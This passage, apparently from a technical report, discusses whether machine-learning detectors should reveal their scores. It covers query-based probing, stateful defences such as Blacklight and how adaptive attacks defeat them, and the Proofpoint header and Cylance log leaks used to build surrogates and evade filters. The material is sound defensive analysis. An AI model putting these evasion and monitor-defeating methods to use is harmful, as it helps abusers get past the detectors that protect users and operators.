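The face-template attack took 513 scores or about 10,360 verdicts. If a matcher allows ten attempts a day, the attack would take 51 days with scores and nearly three years with verdicts. The same limit would not protect the toy detector, because a prober can recover its weights from four scores.

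Many rate limits are far too high to stop probing. Google's image-labelling service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). One verdict-based attack in the paper's experiments needed 14,720 queries on average, which would take about eight minutes at that rate. At the service's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the attack would have cost about $22. A fee high enough to deter it would be unaffordable for an honest business that checks a million images a month.

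An operator can set a much tighter limit by counting queries about the same target. A login system can count all attempts on one person's account, whoever makes them. This works against the face attack because the attack needs every answer to be about that person. But anyone can then lock the owner out by failing on purpose. This kind of limit doesn't work for a spam filter, because its queries have no such target.

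### Delayed and batched answers

Delaying answers slows a prober who needs each one before choosing the next query. SimBA took an average of 1,665 queries to attack a photograph, spread over more than 1,100 successive updates. If the classifier released its answers once a day, those updates would take over three years.

Other methods need few rounds, and solving for the toy detector's weights needs only one. In the face attack, the prober can submit about a hundred strangers' templates on the first day, then run all 513 bisections in parallel, one step of each per day. The attack would take about three weeks, so the operator needs to limit the size of each batch as well.

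Delay also suits some detectors better than others. A website can hold a suspicious comment overnight for moderation, but a shopper won't wait that long for a payment to go through.

### Many accounts

If the only limit is ten verdicts a day per account, a prober with a hundred accounts can get a thousand a day, and the face attack takes under eleven days instead of nearly three years.

Identity checks make each extra account more expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest requiring a valid credit card or phone number, or charging an account fee. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a determined attacker will control many accounts and internet addresses anyway, and cites measurement studies that found this to be common. The accounts don't have to be fake, since several real people can each stay within their limit and pool the answers.

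### Looking for near-duplicates

Most methods for probing image classifiers send long runs of almost identical images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed watching for these runs instead of trying to judge each image by itself. Their system works as follows:

1. A neural network reduces each submitted image to a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists.
2. The system compares the new list with the account's earlier ones and averages the distances to the 50 nearest.
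3. If the average is too small, the system raises an alarm and the operator closes the account.

The alarm was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the quicker one set off 288 alarms per success, so a prober would have needed about that many accounts. The best attempt to disguise the queries cut this to 97 alarms and succeeded 76% of the time. Storing the queries of a client who sent the maximum number for 100 hours would take 5.5 gigabytes, which cost 14 cents a month.

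This design depends on accounts being expensive. Blacklight avoids that assumption by comparing each query with earlier ones from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short overlapping strips and turns each strip into a fixed-length code with a one-way function called a *hash*. A secret value mixed into the hash stops outsiders from predicting the codes. Blacklight keeps 50 codes per image as a *fingerprint* and flags a new image if more than 25 of its codes match those of any single earlier image.

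In tests of five attacks on four classifiers, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within seven queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. When it refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and the operator deletes them every day or so to save space. An attacker who stopped at each refusal and waited for the next deletion would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

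### Refusals are answers too

These results predate any strong adaptive prober for such systems. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a prober can learn from each refusal or ban which queries the system treats as too similar. They adapted six existing attacks to use this information. Against four defences, including Blacklight and the original system by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the best attack's success rate rose from near zero to almost 100%. They tried several changes to the defences, but success rates stayed high.

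Making the similarity check stricter catches more probing but also flags more honest clients. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derive upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these systems.

### Judging the whole run of queries

Newer systems examine the relationships among many queries, which are harder to disguise than the similarity between any two. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. Linked queries form a group, and the group's suspicion score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A second model then examines the pattern of links in the most suspicious groups.

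Suppose an honest client submits two nearly identical photographs with a similarity of 0.9, while a prober sends 100 images, each after the first having a similarity of 0.3 to an earlier one. A system that flags any pair above 0.5 will stop the honest client and miss the prober. Adding up each client's similarities instead gives 0.9 for the honest client and 99 × 0.3, or 29.7, for the prober.

This system flagged 96% of attack queries and 0.04% of honest ones. When attackers used Feng and colleagues' method to adapt to the defence, they succeeded 4% of the time on average, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, another fingerprint system. The system also remained effective when several attacks ran at once, as might happen if probers worked together. It took 2 to 15 milliseconds per query. Storage grows in proportion to the number of queries, so the system keeps only the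 20 most suspicious groups in memory and clears everything once a day.

Even a false positive rate of 0.04% can produce mostly false alarms if probing is rare. If a service received a million honest queries and 100 queries from probers each day, the system would flag about 400 of the honest queries and 96 of those from probers.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at the changes from one query to the next. A prober estimating a gradient might submit x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where x is the current image and each u is a random direction. The two changes are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In an image with thousands of numbers, random directions are almost perpendicular and about equally long, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is close to

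−|u|²/(√2|u| · √2|u|) = −1/2

Ordinary images don't show this regularity. A small neural network checks the last 256 of these cosines for signs of an attack. It detected at least 99.4% of attack queries and falsely flagged at most 0.03% of varied images. Three of four attacks adapted with Feng and colleagues' method never succeeded, and the fourth succeeded 5% of the time.

Unrelated queries mixed in with the prober's own break the pattern that detection relies on. With ten harmless queries for every attack query, detection fell to almost zero. Park and colleagues brought it back above 99% by first discarding queries unlike any recent one. A busy service would need this step anyway, because other customers' queries arrive between the prober's.

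### Where these systems don't help

All of these systems need several queries to recognise a pattern, and Query Provenance Analysis took 20 on average. Twenty queries is early in an attack on a photograph, but too late to protect the toy detector's weights from a prober who sees scores. The method of Park and colleagues would also work less well on the toy detector because random directions in three dimensions are often far from perpendicular.

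A prober can also avoid near-duplicates by using the detector's outputs on thousands of unrelated inputs to build a surrogate or train a text generator. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their system can't detect anything a prober does offline.

The published tests described here also use images, and two honest clients rarely send almost the same image. Card payments have few fields, so the detector may receive nearly identical data when two strangers buy the same item at the same shop.

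### Honest clients who repeat themselves

A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical pictures without probing anything. Researchers have used video frames to test how often their systems would mistake such a client for an attacker. The table gives the share of harmless frames that set off an alarm.

| Honest inputs | Blacklight | PIHA | Newer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from 100 online videos of faces | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.23% (Query Provenance Analysis) |
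| Heads in successive film frames | 25.5% | 26.2% | 18.0% (Park and colleagues) |

The two rows show that a false alarm rate measured on varied images is a poor guide to the rate for clients whose inputs resemble one another. The rows use different videos, so they can't be used to tell which of the newer systems is better.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's own scores to distinguish cameras from probers. The system collects at least 15 similar queries, then tests statistically whether each score depends on those before it. A camera's scores should vary without a trend, while a prober's scores should drift because each query builds on the last answer. The operator can run this test even if clients see only verdicts.

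On large photographs, the new system caught all the attack queries in the test, and 6% of the queries it flagged were honest. Blacklight caught 91% with its usual settings, but 42% of the queries it flagged were honest. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but reduced the share of attack queries it caught to 54%. In a separate test, the new system raised no alarms on 300 honest sequences, including camera stills and noisy copies of a single image.

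A writer revising a draft is harder to distinguish from a prober than a camera is. Someone who checks an essay with an AI-text detector, rewrites a stiff paragraph and checks again sends a series of near-duplicates. If the revisions work, the scores fall steadily, as they would for a prober. The operator can't tell the two apart by the similarity of the submissions or the trend in scores, and the studies above didn't test such a case. The operator can only decide how many revisions to allow before responding, and choose a response that does little harm if the client is honest.

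### What to do after an alarm

Li, Shan and colleagues considered three ways for Blacklight to respond to a flagged query. Banning the account is harsh on an honest client, and a prober can switch to another account. Sending misleading answers takes more computation and record-keeping. They chose to refuse each flagged query, so that an honest client loses only one answer to a false alarm. This works only if the system flags most of the prober's queries. The system by Chen, Carlini and Wagner clears its history after each alarm and flagged fewer than 2% of the prober's queries in the same tests. Attacks still succeeded at least 78% of the time when it refused the queries it flagged.

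Refusing a request is a mild response only when the client has asked for a score and nothing else depends on that score. If an email filter refuses to process a message, the message doesn't arrive. Newsletters go out in thousands of nearly identical copies, so a filter that treated repetition as probing would block many of them.

An operator who bans accounts can make each ban less informative by delaying it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest waiting until the account's total queries reach the next power of two. By their estimate, a ban then reveals at most 4.4 bits about the similarity check, compared with about 5.6 for an immediate ban, but the prober may get up to twice as many queries from each account.

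Slowing the responses suits the writer better. Suppose the first ten versions of a text get instant answers, the next takes a minute, and the wait doubles each time after that. Ten extra versions take 17 hours in total, and twenty take about two years. A writer with a dozen drafts waits only three minutes in total, while someone who needs hundreds of small edits to improve the score can't finish. But the operator has to count versions across all accounts, so two strangers who start from the same template letter may slow each other down.

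The operator can also answer less precisely, for example by giving a full score for the first version of a text and only a verdict for revisions, so the writer still learns whether a new draft passes. Withholding the revision scores makes hill climbing much harder, but a prober can still solve for the weights with a few unrelated texts, because each one gets a full score.

Repeating the earlier version's score would hide the alarm and the effect of the edit, but it would mislead the writer into thinking the revision had changed nothing. The operator must still check the new version before acting on it. Otherwise, a spammer could get a harmless comment accepted and then turn it into an advert through a series of small edits.

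However the operator responds to suspected probing, it should keep a record of the flagged queries and the answers they received. The operator can then work out what the prober has already learned and decide whether to retrain the detector. *SEA* (2023) notes that researchers have paid little attention to logging and sharing evidence of attacks that rely on repeated queries.

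## What do deployed detectors return, and what has leaked?

In 2019, researchers found scores in the headers an email filter wrote and in an antivirus product's log, and used them to get past both. Many detectors now send detailed scores only to a customer's server, where the people being checked can't see them. Very little public evidence shows how much abuse this prevents.

### How Proofpoint's scores got out

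Proofpoint sells an email filter that companies run in front of their mail servers. The filter scores each message, writes the details into a header and passes the message on. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), customers mainly use the header to see the scores in services that handle the mail later.

The header could also reach an outsider:

1. The outsider sends an email to an address that doesn't exist at a company using the filter.
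2. The filter scores the email, adds the header and passes the email to the company's mail server.
3. The mail server finds no such mailbox and returns a bounce message that includes the header.

The outsider then knows how the filter scored an email of their own choosing, without having an account or a mailbox at the company.

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe their code as a way to collect scored emails and build a "copy-cat model" from them. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, in September 2019. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's case record, the email header held several scores, so they checked how the scores correlated and chose one that seemed to reflect an email's overall safety. That score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails, the reverse of a risk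 score.

They then trained a surrogate, a neural network that predicted that score from the words in an email, ignoring word order. By studying the surrogate offline, they found which words had the most influence. "Calculation" and "asset" scored well, while "software" and "unsub" scored badly. They used these findings to write malicious emails, and the live filter gave those emails better scores.

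The surrogate could be rough because it only had to show which words raised or lowered an email's score. But the case record gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how reliably the method worked or how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

### A low severity rating

MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, appeared in March 2020. It rates the leak's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. An attacker could exploit the leak over the internet without logging in or tricking a user, but the entry classes the attack as difficult. The rating is also based on a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

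The rating therefore covers the leaked numbers but not the malicious emails that someone might later use them to deliver. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a somewhat higher score of 4.3 (medium) under the older version of the same rating system.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies the flaw as "incorrect comparison", a type of programming error. CWE-203, the class for observable differences in behaviour, would be a closer fit, and a designer who searches the database for that class could easily miss this flaw.

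### What Proofpoint disputed

Proofpoint accepted that the leak affected every version of the product but argued that it gave spammers little help. It said Pearce and Landers had copied an interim score that the product didn't use directly to block spam. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of its customers also used a second, newer detection engine.

An interim score helps a prober most when the filter combines its engines' scores in a way that lets a low score offset a high one. Suppose two engines give an email risk scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and only the first score leaks. If the filter blocks when the average is at least 0.70, a spammer who lowers the leaked score to 0.5 brings the average down to 0.65 and gets through. If the filter instead blocks when either score is at least 0.70, the second engine's score of 0.8 still gets the email blocked.

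Frequent updates make a surrogate useless only if they change which words help. Proofpoint doesn't say how much a typical email's score changed between updates. The new engine is a better reason to expect protection because it adjusts its scoring separately for each recipient, so scores collected from one address would reveal less about how the filter treats mail to another. Proofpoint concluded that this engine was not susceptible to the researchers' method, but its advisory reports no test.

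Proofpoint recommended that customers set the filter to check that a recipient exists before passing on a message, which stops the bounces. This doesn't help against a spammer who has a mailbox behind the same filter. Customers could also stop adding the header that contains the score, which Proofpoint listed as optional. It said removing the header had "no impact on product effectiveness or core functionality".

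### Leaks outside the interface

Proofpoint's score could reach outsiders without anyone at the company deciding to share it. The filter wrote the score for the customer, and a mail server, often from a different company, returned it in an ordinary error message. Both programs were working normally. A designer who checks only the detector's own responses would miss a leak like this, because it happens after the score has left the detector.

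MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* describes how attackers find outputs that the system doesn't need in order to work and that users weren't meant to see. It says these usually appear in logs and API responses. A paper on filters by NCC Group, a security consultancy, reports finding spam scores, product versions and internal network addresses in email headers. It calls the scores "useful feedback for avoiding spam filtering".

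A designer can look for such leaks by submitting an input as an outsider and checking everything that comes back, including bounces, automatic replies and error pages. PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Model Outputs* lists encryption as a possible defence. In the Proofpoint case, encrypting the header would have hidden the score from an outsider who received the bounce, while the customer's other services could still have read it if they held the key.

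### What the Cylance log added

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses machine learning to judge whether a file is malicious. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got past it. According to PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, they turned on detailed logging, which showed how the product scored a file's reputation and combined its models. From this they worked out which attributes raised or lowered a file's reputation and by how much.

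The researchers also used the log to find a second model whose favourable judgement of a file overrode the main model's verdict. This discovery probably helped them more than any single score, because it showed which model they had to satisfy. An operator who removes numbers from a log but leaves in component names and the order in which components decide may still reveal the more useful information.

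MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls the result against Cylance's antivirus a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, rejected that description and said the technique got past one component in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the technique worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests, and that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

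BlackBerry listed three fixes. It added checks for tampering, improved the model's ability to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The list doesn't include any change to the log. At the company's request, the testing firm SE Labs then altered samples of common malware and tried them on the new version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product stopped every one, but doesn't give the number of samples.

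The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the update to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for tampering. It also expected the researchers' way of recovering a product's features to work on other security products that use machine learning. Hiding the log would have slowed the researchers without removing the weakness. Antivirus software on a customer's own machine is particularly hard to protect this way because the customer can study the program itself.

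### What eight services return

The table shows what eight services returned as of 2025, according to their operators' documentation. Operators revise these details often, so a designer should check the current documentation before copying any of them.

| Service | What it returns | Who receives it | How finely | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (bot check) | Score, higher for likely humans | The site's server | 11 levels from 0.0 to 1.0, or four for projects without a billing account | Sites can match their response to the risk |
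| Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness | Confidence that a live person is at the camera | The business's server | 0 to 100, with decimals | Businesses can set a threshold for their own use |
| Stripe (payments) | Fraud score and risk level | The merchant; the payer should see only a generic decline | 0 to 99 | Merchants can write rules and review payments |
| OpenAI moderation | A flag and a score for each kind of harmful content | The developer | 0 to 1, with many decimals | Developers can apply their own policies |
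| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity for each kind of harmful content | The developer | 0, 2, 4 or 6; optionally 0 to 7 for text | Shows how serious it would be to display the content |
| Gemini safety ratings | Probability band for each kind of harmful content | The developer | Negligible, low, medium or high | Developers can choose the band at which to block |
| Turnitin AI-writing report | Share of the text that looks AI-written | The instructor | Whole percentages, with an asterisk for 1% to 19% | Low scores are more often false alarms |
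| SynthID text detector | Watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain | Whoever runs the detector | Three answers | Operators can tune two thresholds to control errors |

Most of these services give their full output to the business using them, which decides what its visitors learn. With Amazon's face check, for example, the app or web page films the visitor and receives only a notice that the analysis has finished. The business's server then fetches the confidence score. In Amazon's sample code, that server sends the app a yes or no, and the code includes a warning to developers not to rely on the app's copy of the result for authorisation.

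Stripe wants merchants to use its generic decline message even when the bank reports that a card was stolen. The decline itself is still visible, so someone testing stolen cards learns which ones work.

Customers and probers are harder to separate in content moderation, because developers submit text and get the scores directly. Anyone who can open an account can test their own wording, and OpenAI's scores give them the most detail. OpenAI warns developers that model upgrades may shift the scores and require them to adjust their thresholds. Such a shift would also make a prober's surrogate model out of date, but at the expense of extra work for honest developers.

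Azure's levels measure how severe content is, while Gemini's bands measure how likely it is to be harmful, so "medium" from Gemini doesn't correspond to 4 from Azure. For example, a mild insult can be very likely to count as an insult without being severe, while an ambiguous threat may be severe but unlikely to be meant. Both services hide the effect of small changes in wording, except near the edge of a level or band.

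Without a billing account, a project that uses Google's bot check gets only the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, instead of all 11 levels. Each score therefore carries at most 2 bits of information, compared with about 3.5 bits for 11 levels. A site that uses Google's suggested starting threshold of 0.5 still gets the same verdicts, because that threshold falls between 0.3 and 0.7. But someone who tests a bot through an account without billing can still see its score rise from 0.1 to 0.3 while it is below the threshold.

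Turnitin's widest band is at the other end of the scale, where all scores from 1% to 19% look the same. Scores from 20% up appear as exact percentages. This protects students from accusations based on weak evidence, which is Turnitin's stated reason for it. It does little to hinder probing, because someone who starts with a high score and can see the report could watch the score fall one percentage point at a time. Turnitin limits probing mainly by showing the report to instructors but not, by default, to students.

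SynthID's detector can abstain by answering "uncertain", which lets an operator set separate limits on how often it wrongly reports a watermark and how often it misses one. The stated purpose, as with Turnitin's asterisk, is to avoid mistaken conclusions. A coarse answer from any of these services is therefore weak evidence that its operator was worried about probing or had tested whether coarse answers slow a prober down.

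### What the security guidance recommends

MITRE advises operators to return only the outputs an application needs. The July 2026 version of its *ATLAS* recommends withholding confidence scores, rankings, labels and other data about the model, or making them less precise. MITRE aims only to make copying and step-by-step evasion "more difficult". An earlier version, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, gave a short list of methods that included showing fewer results, using broader labels and reducing numerical precision. Neither version gives a safe number of decimal places, which depends heavily on the detector.

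*ATLAS* treats query limits as a separate measure. It recommends applying them to each user, access key, organisation and device, and watching for people who spread queries over several accounts. It warns that limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or that work on an offline copy. The Proofpoint researchers did their analysis on such a copy, so a limit could not slow them down once they had collected enough scores.

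The security non-profit OWASP similarly recommends rounding scores, replacing them with broad ranges or removing them (*Input threats*, "Obscure confidence"). It makes an exception where people need the confidence value to do their job, as in medical decision support, but even there recommends giving as little detail as the task allows. It also tells operators to check that the change doesn't make the system too inaccurate for its purpose.

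OWASP warns that an attacker can still estimate a hidden score by submitting similar inputs and seeing whether the answer changes. It compares this measure to *gradient masking*, a kind of defence that hides the slope an attacker would follow but leaves the model just as easy to fool, and considers such defences fragile when used alone. Because the benefit varies so much between models, OWASP tells operators to test for it.

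OWASP also covers cases where a vendor supplies the model and another business deploys it. If that business is better placed to hide the scores, the vendor can tell it that it is expected to hide them. Proofpoint's customers were in that position because they could turn the header off, but they first had to know that their own mail servers might send it to strangers.

NIST emphasizes strengthening the model more than limiting what it returns. The mitigations it considers most promising against evasion are training on attacked inputs, averaging predictions over noisy copies of an input, and proving mathematically that small changes to an input can't alter the output. The first two can lower accuracy, and proofs take a great deal of computation. NIST also notes that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Returning a coarser answer is therefore a poor substitute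 for a stronger detector, though it can supplement one.

### How little is known about real abuse

The two leaks show what skilled researchers could do, but they are little evidence of how often criminals do the same. *ATLAS* records both as exercises, its term for research and testing, rather than as incidents. It rates the technique of finding unintended model outputs as "demonstrated" and some other techniques as "realized".

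The available evidence suggests that many real attackers use simpler methods than the optimisation that dominates research. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation, and may not have needed any score to do this.

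However, the study covered only pages the detector could not classify confidently, so it would have missed some of the most successful probing. If an attacker had used returned scores to make a page look clearly safe to the detector, the page would have passed without going to an analyst.

The evidence on face checks has a similar gap. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. The total includes only attempts the company noticed, and it doesn't show how many people adjusted a disguise after seeing the result of an earlier try.

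Even an operator with full records would find it hard to measure the benefit of hiding scores. After a leak, an operator usually changes several things at once, as BlackBerry did, so a later fall in abuse could have several causes. A controlled trial could give detailed scores to half the customers and score bands to the rest, but each group would need a separately trained detector. If the groups shared one, a prober could learn from the detailed scores and then attack the customers who received bands. Abuse might then be equally common in both groups, and the operator could wrongly conclude that hiding scores makes no difference. Even with separate detectors, the operator would have to check that what a prober learned from one didn't help against the other.

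## When should the score be disclosed anyway?

Disclosure is worth its risks when people could not otherwise challenge a mistake, or when a person can lower the score only by behaving better. The main disclosure laws rarely require an exact number, and all of them leave the operator some room to limit what a prober learns.

### The people a detector gets wrong

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and a language model wrote 200 of them. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written essays will flag 180 students who used the model and 98 who didn't, so more than a third of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

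A student who learns only that the detector flagged an essay can't tell whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99 against a threshold of 0.70. Knowing the score was 0.71 would let the student argue that rewording one sentence might have changed the result. But the score can mislead a panel that reads 0.99 as a 99% chance of cheating, since the real chance depends on how many students cheat. Reasons and a human review may help the student more than the number. Still, a student contesting a decision needs information about one essay, after the event, whereas a prober usually needs answers about many inputs.

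Outside researchers also need many answers from a detector to test it. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays people wrote for an English-language test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The researchers could make this comparison because the detectors were open to the public.

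An audit doesn't always need scores. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It compared the returned labels with the true ones and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Scores would let an auditor calculate the error rates at any threshold, which matters if customers set their own.

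Either kind of audit takes many queries. To measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.4 percentage points, an auditor needs around 2,500 honest inputs. That is nearly ten times the 256 verdicts Yao's simulated prober needed to beat a simple image-origin detector. An operator who wants to permit audits therefore can't rely on a query limit alone and has to check who the auditors are.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

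Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher system should remain secure even if it falls into enemy hands, so only the key should need protecting. Soldiers lose equipment and change sides, and an army can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole cipher system.

If a detector depends on secrecy and every customer runs the same model, a prober who learns to beat one copy can beat them all. The researchers who got past CylancePROTECT showed this for many of the malicious files they tried. The operator may not notice, because the detector classifies the inputs that get through as harmless.

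A learned detector has no obvious key to replace, because its secret weights are also what does the detecting. A new random cryptographic key is as good as the old one and unrelated to it, but retraining a detector on similar data tends to produce a similar detector with many of the same blind spots. And while a nearly correct key is useless, a nearly correct copy of a detector's weights can be almost as useful as the original.

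Some detectors contain a secret key, such as the pattern in a watermark. The operator can choose a new pattern for new images, but the detector's answers leak the pattern, and images already in circulation still carry the old one. Checking a digital signature doesn't leak the key. The publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that doesn't reveal the private one. An operator can therefore give everyone a signature checker with no limit on queries. But a signature stored alongside an image is easy to strip off, so publishers also use watermarks.

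Kerckhoffs's principle is more useful as a test of a detector than as a reason to publish it. A designer can give a tester the full model and see how many bad inputs get through. If the detector stops 95% of them while its weights are secret but 10% once they are known, the operator is relying on a secret that it can't easily replace. Publishing the detector doesn't necessarily make it safer. Cryptographers trust public ciphers because many experts have tried to break them, but a small company's spam filter may attract far more spammers than helpful experts.

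### When everyone knows the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats publishing the rule outright as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features if the benefit of a better verdict exceeds the effort or expense of the change. In one example, a school favours children with many books at home. The number of books predicts success until parents hear about the rule and buy books that nobody reads.

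For example, suppose that in the toy detector, comments with log-odds below 0.847 are honest and the rest are spam, so the original threshold is exactly right. An author gains 2 if a comment gets through and loses 4 for each unit by which they lower its log-odds to disguise it. They will therefore lower the log-odds by at most 0.5.

If the operator publishes the log-odds threshold of 0.847, spam with log-odds of up to 1.347 gets through. The operator can anticipate this and publish a threshold of 0.347 instead, which corresponds to a score of 0.586.

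| Comment (x1, x2, x3) | True log-odds | Published threshold 0.847 | Published threshold 0.347 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), honest | −1.0 | allowed | allowed |
| (2, 1, 1), honest | 0.7 | allowed | allowed after a change costing 1.41 |
| (2, 0, 0), spam | 1.0 | allowed after a change costing 0.61 | blocked, since a change would cost 2.61 |
| (2, 1, 0), spam | 1.5 | blocked, since a change would cost 2.61 | blocked |

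The stricter threshold classifies all four comments correctly even though everyone knows it, but one honest author now has to pay 1.41 to look less suspicious. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues prove that gaining accuracy this way always increases the burden on people who deserved to pass, and show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

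The solution depends on everyone having the same costs. Suppose spammers have software that halves their costs to 2 per unit. The threshold must then be 0 or lower to stop the spam with log-odds of 1.0. But the honest author at 0.7 gives up once the threshold is 0.2 or lower, so no published threshold gets both comments right. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the operator knows the costs, that everyone knows the exact rule and that a change in features doesn't alter what the person deserves. A professional spammer and a first-time commenter are unlikely to have the same costs or know the rule equally well.

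### When people have to guess the rule

Keeping the rule secret can make the operator's decisions less accurate. In the model of *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), people see some past decisions, guess the rule and adapt to their guess. The *price of opacity* is the classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it.

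Suppose the toy detector uses the stricter threshold of 0.347, but everyone believes it is 0.847. The honest author at 0.7 sees no need to change the comment, and the detector blocks it. The spammer at 1.0 lowers the log-odds to just under 0.847 and is also blocked, but would have been blocked even if the threshold had been published. Secrecy therefore makes the decision about the honest author wrong without correcting any other decision.

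A short calculation shows when this must happen. Suppose the classifier is wrong about a share e of people when they know the rule, and that secrecy changes the verdict for a share s. At most e of those changes can correct an existing error, so at least s − e create a new one. The error rate therefore rises by at least

s − 2e

If a published rule has an error rate of 3% and keeping it secret changes the verdict for 10% of people, secrecy adds at least 4 percentage points of error. The more accurate the published rule is, the fewer changed verdicts it takes for secrecy to increase the error.

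This comparison uses the same classifier in both cases. An operator keeping the rule secret could choose a different one, such as the original threshold of 0.847, which requires no change from honest authors. Ghalme and colleagues' result therefore doesn't prove that the best public rule beats the best secret one. It applies to operators who tighten a threshold expecting honest people to adapt, but don't tell them how.

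Secrecy also affects people unequally. A prober can find the toy threshold from a few verdicts, while someone who comments twice a year has to guess. If a threshold is easy to discover, keeping it secret mainly misleads honest people.

An operator can also tell people part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial disclosure can improve accuracy even though it makes manipulation easier. For a detector, this might mean publishing which kinds of behaviour count against a user but not how much each one counts.

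### Deliberately muted scores

If people manipulate a feature because it affects the decision, the operator can make it affect the decision less. Frankel and Kartik (2022) analyse this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. In a simple version, a lender wants to set each person's credit limit according to their quality q. The lender sees only a feature x, which people can inflate, and gives that feature a weight w. People inflate it more when w is larger, and some are better at this than others:

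x = q + w·g

Here g is a person's skill at gaming. Suppose that q and g are independent and each has a variance of 1. The lender can subtract the average amount of gaming, so only the differences between people cause errors. The average squared error in the credit limit is then

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from paying too little attention to the feature, and the second is the loss from gaming.

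| Weight w | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the feature) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 (take the feature at face value) | 1.00 |

The best weight is about 0.59, but it is hard to stick to. Once people have adjusted to it, they game less, so the data are more reliable and a weight of 0.74 would predict quality better. If people expect the lender to raise the weight, they will game more, and the two sides end up at a weight of 0.68 with a larger error. The lender therefore has to commit to using the data less than seems sensible once the data arrive.

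Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents*, first circulated in 2019, suggests that a separate scoring company can make this commitment. The company sees all of a person's features but gives the lender only one score. The score underweights some features, which discourages people from distorting them, and overweights others so that it is still right on average. The lender can't undo this weighting without the original features. In this model, the lender makes better decisions with the score than with everything the scoring company knows. This is an argument for a detector to give less detail to the customer as well as to the visitor.

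*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives another reason for caution. When more observers can see a person's behaviour, that person gains more by gaming it, so the information can become less useful to those who already used it. A fraud score that starts to affect insurance prices as well as payments could become less reliable for both.

These models reduce the reward for gaming but don't hide the rule. A prober can recover a muted weight from exact scores as easily as any other. Both approaches also rely on people responding in proportion to what they gain. A spammer who only needs to cross a threshold may make the same changes whether the feature counts for much or little, as long as the changes are easy enough. Unlike muting, rounding a score into bands leaves a large reward at the edge of each band.

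### Changes that fake merit and changes that earn it

Some people respond to a rule by doing what the operator wants, although in the models above every change is a disguise. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) study how to encourage this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, people divide their effort between several activities, and the weights in the rule determine which activity raises their score most for the effort.

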